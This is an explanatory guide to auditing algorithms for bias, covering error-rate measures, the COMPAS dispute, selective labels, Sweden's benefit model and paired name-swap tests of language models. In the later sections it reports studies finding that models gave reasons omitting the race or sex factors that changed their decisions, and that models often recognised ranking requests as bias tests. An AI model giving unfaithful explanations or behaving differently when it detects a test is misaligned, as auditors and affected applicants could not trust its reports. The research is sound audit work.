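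The system judges 87% of the claims correctly. A system that flagged none of them would judge 90% correctly, so accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare.

If the system produces scores, the auditor can also check their calibration, as with the estimates of group membership described earlier. In every group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% should have the predicted outcome. Otherwise, the same score means a different likelihood depending on a person's group.

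A "positive" is a case that the system selects, and being selected may be good or bad for the person. In a fraud check, a false positive puts an honest claimant under investigation. If the positive decision is to grant a loan, a false negative harms an applicant by refusing a loan they would have repaid. An audit report should therefore state which decision it counts as positive.

Each error rate uses only some of the people in a group, so its sample can be much smaller than the group. Among 200 claimants from a small group, perhaps 20 made mistakes. If the system missed five of those 20, the false negative rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%.

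### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool from the US company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

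| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk score, while White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low one. Northpointe replied that precision was about the same for both groups, so a judge could read a higher-risk score the same way for both. ProPublica answered that the results looked very different to the defendants the tool had misclassified.

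Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the data supported both claims. The scores were roughly calibrated by race, and precision was similar at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones. But the error rates were unequal at every cut-off.

The scores were less consistent between the sexes. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who interpreted the rating the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

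The ground truth in this dispute is also questionable, because an arrest is not the same as a crime (the label problem described earlier). *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in assembling the data included too many reoffenders, raising the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts precision, which depends on how common reoffending is, but has little effect on the error rates, because each covers only people who reoffended or only people who did not.

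### Why the measures conflict

The dispute has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a tool has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
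| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged (20%) | 100 | 160 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

The tool makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, yet a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and 50% in group B, because group B has fewer reoffenders and more people who do not reoffend. To raise precision in group B to 80% without missing more reoffenders, the developer would have to cut the number of people wrongly flagged from 160 to 40. The false positive rate would then be 5% in group B and still 20% in group A.

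Chouldechova expresses the relationship as an equation. If *p* is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is precision, then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have the same values for both error rates. (The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, or never flags a reoffender at all.)

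Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They asked when a score can meet three conditions:

- It is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A calibrated score can give both groups the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average among people who don't, only when the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every case perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. Suppose that in both groups the people who reoffend have an average score of *y* and the others have an average of *x*. Then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. Two groups with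 different values of *p* can both satisfy this only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the score is always right.

The theorem applies to human judgement as well as to software. Accepting small deviations from the conditions does not help much, because a score can nearly satisfy all three only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Under the theorem, equal precision made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but not the particular imbalance in ProPublica's data. With the base rates in that data, a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, but the actual ratio was 1.9.

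Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up, so the auditor has to choose, and the consequences of each mistake are the best guide. Where a flag brings a penalty, the false positive rate measures how often people who did nothing to deserve the penalty are flagged. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the difference in average extra punishment between two groups' non-reoffenders is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, a 12-month addition would give Black defendants who did not reoffend about 2.6 months more extra punishment, on average, than White defendants who did not reoffend. Where a flag brings help, as in the health programme described earlier, the false negative rate matters more because it measures how many of the people who needed help were missed.

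Calibration matters to anyone who relies on the score, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. If the actual rates were 50% in group A and 20% in group B, a score that gave everyone their group's rate would be perfectly calibrated within each group without using any other information about the individual. Equalising error rates may require a different cut-off for each group, which could be unlawful. The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the results and publish the others alongside it.

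### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these measures require ground truth for everyone, and many organisations have it for only some people. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI would have refused someone a loan officer had approved, the company could use its records to check whether the AI was right. When the AI would have approved someone the officer had refused, the company couldn't check because there was no loan.

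For example, suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from each group, and 540 of those 600 repay. The records look identical for both groups. But if 100 of the 400 people refused in group A would have repaid, the lender turned away 100 of that group's 640 good borrowers (16%). If 300 of the 400 refused in group B would have repaid, it turned away 300 of 840 (36%). The records are consistent with any figure from 0% to 43% for either group.

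The auditor can still calculate selection rates, which do not depend on repayment, and the repayment rate among approved borrowers. But error rates calculated only from approved borrowers can be badly wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit algorithms on approved applicants gave misleading results about the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

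*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses training a second model to predict the missing outcomes as one response. This works only if refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same recorded details. Often they don't, because the decision depended on something nobody wrote down, such as a loan officer noticing that an applicant's documents looked forged. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that applicants make hidden choices too, since some turn down the terms they are offered.

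### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most reliable remedy is for the organisation to accept a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If the lender in the example approved a random 100 of the 400 people it would have refused in each group, about 25 in group A and 75 in group B would repay. The auditor could then estimate that about 100 of the 400 in group A and 300 of the 400 in group B would have repaid. About 100 of the approved loans would go bad, harming the borrowers who default as well as the lender.

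*Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to reduce this cost. Its method collects outcomes only from the group that still needs more cases, rather than from every refused applicant who comes along until both groups have enough. In tests on existing datasets, the paper's methods cost around 50% less than simpler ones. These datasets already contained everyone's outcome, so the tests didn't require lenders to make bad loans.

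Random decisions would be unacceptable in some settings, such as releasing defendants or withdrawing life support. But where cases reach human decision-makers more or less at random, the auditor can use the differences between the decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method for this called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. The auditor takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 10 whom a model rates as riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so the auditor can compare them with the outcomes of the stricter judge's 80.

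Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between judges to estimate error rates for each race. New York City assigned bail judges by rota, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant saw. They had records of 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges. For each judge, they compared the share of defendants released with the share of those released who then missed a court date or were rearrested. They extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone, and estimated that about 35% of all White defendants and 44% of all Black defendants would have missed a court date or been rearrested if released.

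They then made a similar calculation for a model they had trained to recommend whom to release. Its inputs did not include race. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, it recommended releasing White defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Most of the gap arose among defendants who would have committed misconduct. The researchers estimated that the model recommended releasing about 65% of the White defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. An auditor who looked only at defendants who would have behaved well might have missed the disparity.

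If Arnold and colleagues had used only released defendants, their estimate of the gap would have been 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore had little effect here, but the judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. A lender that approves a fifth of its applicants has far more missing outcomes. The method also depends on extending the trend beyond what most judges did, and it requires cases to be assigned to decision-makers almost at random, which many organisations cannot do.

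Some methods use expert agreement to fill in missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest doing this for cases where experts consistently make the same decision. If nearly every loan officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the auditor records that applicant as someone who would have defaulted. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this assumes that consistent rejection implies a bad outcome. That assumption is dangerous in a bias audit because the experts may share a prejudice.

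Experts can instead review past cases and judge what would have happened under a different decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment decisions left it unknown whether they could have recovered neurologically. It uses ordinary measures where the outcome is certain and expert opinion where it is not, and treats the opinions as imperfect guesses. Keeping the two kinds of case separate is sensible because combining them would make the result look more certain than it is. The experts should not see the original decision, the model's output or, where possible, the person's group.

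Reviewing such cases is still better than assuming that past decisions were right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predictions about recovery after cardiac arrest, warns of self-fulfilling prophecies. If a model predicts that a patient will not recover, doctors may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction.

If none of these remedies is available, the auditor can report a range. Suppose a system would approve 650 applicants. Loan officers had approved 550 of them and refused the other 100, and 500 of the 550 repaid. Between 500 and 600 of the system's 650 borrowers would repay, depending on how many of those 100 would repay. D'Amour explains how a trial by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow such a range. In the trial, randomly chosen decision-makers receive the AI's advice. The trial can measure how much the advice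 changes the quality of human decisions, but it can only set limits on how well the AI would do alone.

### Sweden's benefit checks

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had the random sample that most auditors lack. It used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming an allowance for time off work to care for a sick child. The agency refused for three years to give journalists useful information about its models. But its supervisory body released data from an earlier review, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*.

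The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each found a mistake. The model selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The model's selections were enough to calculate precision but not error rates, because they did not show how many people with correct claims the model did not select.

Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate the missing figures. For example, men made up 43.94% of the sample, so the journalists estimated that about 429,600 of the 977,730 applicants were men. They then used the share of men's claims in the sample that were correct to estimate how many of these men had correct claims. To get the false positive rate for men, they divided the number of men wrongly flagged by that estimate. The rates were tiny because the model flagged only about 0.5% of applicants, so the journalists reported the ratios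 between groups.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background compared with Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree compared with degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below-median income compared with above-median | 3.0 times | 3 times | 1.09 times |

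The evidence of bias is strongest for women. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men, so a difference in base rates cannot explain why the model wrongly flagged them more often. The model's precision was also lower for women.

The measures conflict for people with a foreign background, meaning that they or both their parents were born abroad. Among people with correct claims, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. But among people who were flagged, investigators found mistakes more often in the group with a foreign background. As with COMPAS, a critic could cite the false positive rate and the agency could cite precision. However, people with a foreign background made up a larger share of those flagged than of those with mistakes in the random sample, so differences in how often people made mistakes did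 not explain the whole disparity.

This model would have passed the agency's own fairness check. The check first compared each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people flagged. A group needed further examination only if its share had doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. Women could therefore have made up 50% of applicants and 74% of those flagged without needing further examination. People with degrees were the only group to fail this step, because their share had halved. They passed the next step, which compared their share of all flags with their share of correct flags.

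Försäkringskassan did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that a wrongful selection was not a disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision. This argument is hard to accept because an investigation can delay money that a family needs, and the agency would not explain why it had a fairness check if being selected did no harm.

The analysis has some weaknesses. The random sample was small, and the journalists could not use the data to examine combined groups such as women with a foreign background. A "mistake" could be accidental. The comparison also assumes that investigators applied the same standard to random cases as to cases the model selected. Without access to the model, nobody outside the agency could say which decision factors were responsible.

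Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the model during the inspection. The authority closed the case that November, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency told the magazine that it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to resume using the model, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

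### Outcome tests

An auditor with no random sample can use an outcome test, which compares the groups' success rates among the people selected. If approved borrowers from group B repay more often than those from group A, the lender may have set a higher standard for group B. The test requires no information about people the lender refused.

The trouble is that the average person selected may be very different from the person who only just qualified. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, whatever their group:

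| | Approved with an 85% chance | Approved with a 95% chance | Share of approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 300 | 92.5% |
| Group B | 300 | 100 | 87.5% |

The lender used the same cut-off for everyone, but group B had more people near it, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the lender was more generous to group B.

The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 200 people in group A with an 85% chance of repaying and 200 with a 95% chance. In group B, it approves 400 people with a 90% chance but refuses everyone with an 85% chance. Approved borrowers in both groups repay 90% of the time, so the test detects no discrimination, even though group B had to meet a higher standard.

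Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* avoids it by comparing defendants at the margin, those a judge only just releases or detains. If judges are biased against Black defendants, White defendants at the margin will commit more misconduct than Black ones. For a system that produces scores, the auditor can compare people just above the cut-off, which amounts to checking calibration at that point. Few people may score that close to the cut-off, so the comparison may need several years of data.

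The precision figures from Sweden are a form of outcome test and have the same weakness. Higher precision for people with a foreign background does not prove that the model treated them leniently.

### Testing without ground truth

Sometimes auditors cannot establish what the correct decision was. An employer cannot observe how a rejected candidate would have performed, and managers may disagree about what good performance is. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is a reliable source of correct answers. Two kinds of test can still expose possible faults.

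An auditor can compare the system's decisions with those that another system for the same job, or an earlier version, makes on the same cases. For example, a lender might run 10,000 old applications, 2,000 of them from group B, through its current model and a planned replacement. If the new model refuses 300 people whom the current one would approve, 250 of them in group B, and the models agree on all the other applications, the approval rate falls by 12.5 percentage points for group B and by 0.6 points for everyone else. The auditor can then have staff review those 300 applications instead of all 10,000.

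When two systems disagree, either may be wrong. The old model, for example, may have been too generous to group B. Two systems can also agree and both be wrong, because models trained on the same biased records, or built by people with the same blind spots, may make the same mistakes. Systems from different vendors can disagree for good reasons, for instance if one predicts any missed payment and the other predicts only complete default. If no comparable system exists, the auditor could build one, but a simple substitute will usually be less accurate than the system it checks.

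The other test, called metamorphic testing, checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change, so the auditor doesn't need to know the right output for any one case. An auditor of a hiring system might assume that more relevant experience should never lower a candidate's score. The auditor submits 1,000 applications, 500 from men and 500 from women, then resubmits them with two more years of relevant experience. If the score falls for 10 men and 50 women, the system has violated the assumption in 60 cases, five times as often for women as for men.

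The result's reliability depends on whether the auditor is right about how the change should affect the decision. For example, an employer might reasonably prefer less experience for a trainee post. The altered application may also describe an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience, and a strange output in that case proves little. If the system gives different answers to the same application, as many language models do, the auditor has to submit each version several times to separate the effect of the change from random variation.

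A relation can also be too weak to detect unequal treatment. A system could satisfy the relation that more experience never lowers a score, yet add six points to men's scores and only two to women's for the same two extra years. The auditor would need to test whether the increase is similar for both sexes. That test would still miss a system that took ten points off every woman's score, because the deduction would be the same before and after the change in experience. To detect the deduction, the auditor would have to change the candidate's sex and compare the scores.

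## Changing one attribute and comparing the answers

An auditor runs a paired test by submitting two versions of a case that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and comparing the decisions. The test needs no ground truth and no records of past decisions. Economists used a version of this test to study employers long before auditors applied it to software.

### From job adverts to software

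The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The two economists sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight extra years of experience did.

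An employer might have noticed two identical résumés with different names, so each advert usually got four different résumés, two with White names and two with Black names. The names were assigned at random, so differences in résumé quality evened out over thousands of applications. But the experiment could not show whether a particular applicant would have done better under another name.

With software, the auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only one attribute, and compare the two decisions directly, as long as the system keeps no memory of the first submission.

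### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect cases that resemble those the system really judges.
2. Choose the attribute and decide how to signal it, for example through names and pronouns.
3. Make two versions of each case and check that nothing else differs.
4. Submit each version separately and in random order.
5. Count the pairs in which the decision changed, keeping the two directions apart.

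If the system can give different answers to the same input, the auditor should also submit some pairs of identical inputs to see how often the decision changes by chance.

Suppose an auditor submits each of 2,000 job applications twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. In 90 pairs only the woman's version gets an interview, in 50 only the man's does, and in the other 1,860 both versions get the same decision. The net effect is (90 − 50) / 2,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of women.

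McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the name made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the 140 changes should split roughly 70 to 70. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 40² / 140 ≈ 11.4.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more less than once in 1,000 tries. (Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more cautious and gives 10.9 here.)

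The test is sensitive because it ignores the pairs in which the answer did not change. If about half of all applications got an interview, an auditor who treated the two selection rates as coming from different people and applied the ordinary z-test would get a *z* of only about 1.3 and miss the effect.

A net effect of zero doesn't prove that the attribute is irrelevant. If 70 decisions changed in each direction, 7% of applicants would have got a different decision under the other name. The system might favour women for some jobs and men for others, or its answers might vary at random. Splitting the results by job and comparing them with those from the identical pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

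### Why stated reasons cannot replace the test

Reading a language model's explanations of its decisions is no substitute for this comparison. An explanation is more output from the model, not a record of the calculation that produced the decision, so it can leave out a factor that changed the result.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a hiring scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. They examined the model's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision had changed with the candidate's race or sex, and found that none of it acknowledged either as a factor.

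*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who had not seen the other. A lender that copied the first into a refusal letter would give the applicant a misleading reason.

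A model's mention of a factor doesn't prove that the factor affected its decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely ethnicity, and in loan cases it sometimes added that this was irrelevant. An auditor can use such comments to choose which attributes to test, but has to change an attribute to find out whether it affects the decision.

### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

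An ordinary paired test covers only the attributes that the auditor thinks of changing. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for others. They tested seven language models on three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding 2,500 loan applications and deciding 1,500 university applications. The loan and university applications were synthetic. For each task, the method worked as follows:

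1. Software sorted the applications into ten groups of similar cases and picked three from each. A language model read these 30 applications and proposed factors that might sway a decision. It did not see the tested models' answers.
2. A language model rewrote applications in two versions, one with the factor and one without. Another model discarded factors whose rewrites changed too much else. In the hiring task, 90 of 260 proposed factors remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.
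3. The researchers dropped any factor that the tested model already cited as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, because they were looking for hidden factors.
4. They submitted the pairs in stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number each time, and applied McNemar's test.
5. To allow for the many tests, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. With 80 factors, a p-value would have to be below about 0.0006. This is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg correction described earlier, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm.
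6. They stopped testing a factor early if the evidence was already overwhelming, or if the factor had less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance. This saved about a third of the queries. The threshold for early success was very strict, since checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm.
7. Where the decision had changed, another model checked whether the stated reasoning cited the factor. The researchers dropped the factor if more than 30% of these answers did.

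The hidden effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed.

The search also found factors that the researchers had not specified in advance. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application was in formal language. Both versions and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured applications in flawless English over ones with grammatical errors. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. Writing style and fluency are not protected attributes, but they could easily act as proxies for national origin or education.

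Because the method looks for hidden factors, it leaves out acknowledged ones, which may matter more. In a follow-up test, proficiency in English changed one model's hiring decisions by 21.5 points, but it did not count as hidden because it was mentioned in 79% of the model's answers. An auditor looking for bias should report such factors too.

The researchers tested how many hidden biases the method would miss by instructing a model to apply a bias without mentioning it. The method detected 85% of these planted biases. For the effects it found in the original models, the reported 95% confidence intervals are too wide, because the researchers calculated them as if the two versions of each application came from separate samples. This ignores the pairing, as the z-test did above. A third of the intervals include zero, but because they are too wide, this casts less doubt on the effects than it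 normally would.

A larger limitation is that the method tests only the factors that the first model proposes. Someone who knows the organisation or the applicants may suggest others.

### Why hiring audits find opposite biases

Arcuschin and colleagues found that all the gender effects favoured women and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found biases in the same directions, but the two findings are not fully independent because the later study reused the earlier study's résumés.

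Karvonen and Marks began with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. When they added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. For example, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Asking three leading models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

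*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in favour of men. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate each candidate's salary. Each model was tested in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

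These studies used different models, and the direction of bias seems to have changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Developers may have overcorrected while training models not to discriminate. Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest this, but they had no direct evidence.

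The task also affects the result. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Tests that forced a model to choose between people mostly favoured women, while the models' free writing tended to follow traditional stereotypes. The same model could prefer a woman for an interview and still describe her in stereotyped terms. The tests agreed no better than chance on which models were the most biased, so a low score on one test is a poor reason to choose a model.

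Results also depend on how the prompt signals race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for advice about health, pay and the law. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. The advice given to Black and White users differed little when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, but often differed when it was dialect or a label. In legal advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, some cues suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

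The wording of a job advert can also affect which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording gave non-White candidates an advantage, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage.

### Results on more recent models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the confidence interval made a gap of more than about half a point unlikely.

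This is good evidence that these models have little bias in response to names in simple prompts. It is weaker evidence about an employer's real system, because the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked nearly unbiased until the prompts became realistic. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic applications for each task.

Asking a model to rank candidates side by side has a further problem, which is that the model may recognise the request as a test and behave differently in ordinary use. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models tested always ranked them equally. Asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of bias or fairness about 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties may just reflect the identical qualifications.

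To get more useful rankings, the researchers mixed strong and weak applications and rotated the names among them. Over many requests, each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list, but no single request revealed the comparison. The models then described only 2% of requests as bias tests. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, at least as much as any effect of race the researchers measured. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

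### Whether only one thing changed

A paired test measures the effect of everything that differs between the two versions, which may be more than the auditor intended.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that the names used in such audits can signal social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name. They found little relationship, so class probably did not explain their result. But they studied employers in 2001 and 2002, and a language model may associate the same names with different things.

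Names can also signal age. Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from birth records for 1974 to 1979, so the names suited applicants in their twenties. Today the same names might suggest someone about 50. If the Black names on an auditor's list were most popular in the 1970s and the White names in the 1990s, the test would partly measure age bias. Auditors can reduce this problem by matching names on birth year and social background, using many names for each group, and checking that the result does not depend on a few unusual ones.

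Adding more signals of an attribute can make an application more realistic but the results harder to interpret. In the salary study, the male and female versions differed in their names, pronouns and descriptions, so a man might be called a "technical lead" where a woman was called a "people manager". Keita and colleagues then gave both versions the same descriptions in a separate test of 300 résumés and four models. The man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate significantly in only four of eight combinations of model and role. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

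Edits by a language model can introduce unintended differences. In one pair from the test of writing style, the casual version requested money for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times". The formal version said the trip would let the applicant's family recharge and "create lasting memories". The model being audited rejected the first and approved the second, but it may have been responding to the mention of family rather than the formal tone. Comparing a sample of pairs by eye would catch mistakes like this.

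Some edited cases are also implausible. If the auditor changes "Emily" to "Greg" on a résumé that mentions captaining a women's rowing team, the contradiction itself might change the system's answer. Changing the team as well makes the résumé consistent, but then the two versions differ in more than the name.

Removing the name from a résumé does not necessarily hide the person's demographic group either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research showing that the text of anonymised résumés can still reveal it. Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymised résumés and found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges.

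College names also indicate prestige and location, so Karvonen and Marks tested whether race explained the effect. They used other data to identify activity patterns in the models that corresponded to race. When they neutralised these patterns, the gap shrank, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. An auditor with only black-box access cannot run this check.

### Counterfactual fairness

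A deeper problem is that a protected attribute can influence other facts about a person. If someone had been of another race, they might have grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to a different school. A paired test that changes only the stated race leaves those facts unchanged.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that takes these influences into account. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had they belonged to a different group, with everything that depends on group membership changed too. In symbols,

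P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *x*, *a*).

Here *a* is the person's actual group, *x* is their other recorded information and *y* is a possible decision. *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group *a*′. The two probabilities must be equal for every possible decision and every alternative group.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars would therefore overcharge that group, even if it never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

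To put invented numbers on this, suppose each driver has a score for liking red cars. The score equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 2 points for members of group B. The insurer charges €500 plus €50 for each point. A driver from group B with a score of 5 pays €750. The counterfactual calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the driver's aggressiveness from what is known: 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the driver's group from B to A.
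3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The score would be 3, so the premium would be €650.

The driver pays €100 more because of their group, so the premium is not counterfactually fair. The insurer could fix this by subtracting 2 points from the score of everyone in group B before calculating the premium.

| | Original premium | Premium adjusted for group |
|---|---|---|
| Driver from group B with a score of 5 | €750 | €650 |
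| Same driver with only the group changed | €750 | €750 |
| Same driver with the group and score changed | €650 | €650 |

The original premium passes the paired test, because changing only the group has no effect on it, but it fails the counterfactual test. The results are reversed for the adjusted premium. The adjustment would also be unlawful in many settings because it uses ethnicity directly.

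To apply the counterfactual test, the auditor has to know what causes what. The answer above depends on the assumption that group membership adds exactly 2 points. In a real case, experts might disagree about, for example, how much ethnicity influences income, or whether it does at all. The data alone often cannot settle this, so two careful auditors could reach different conclusions about the same system.

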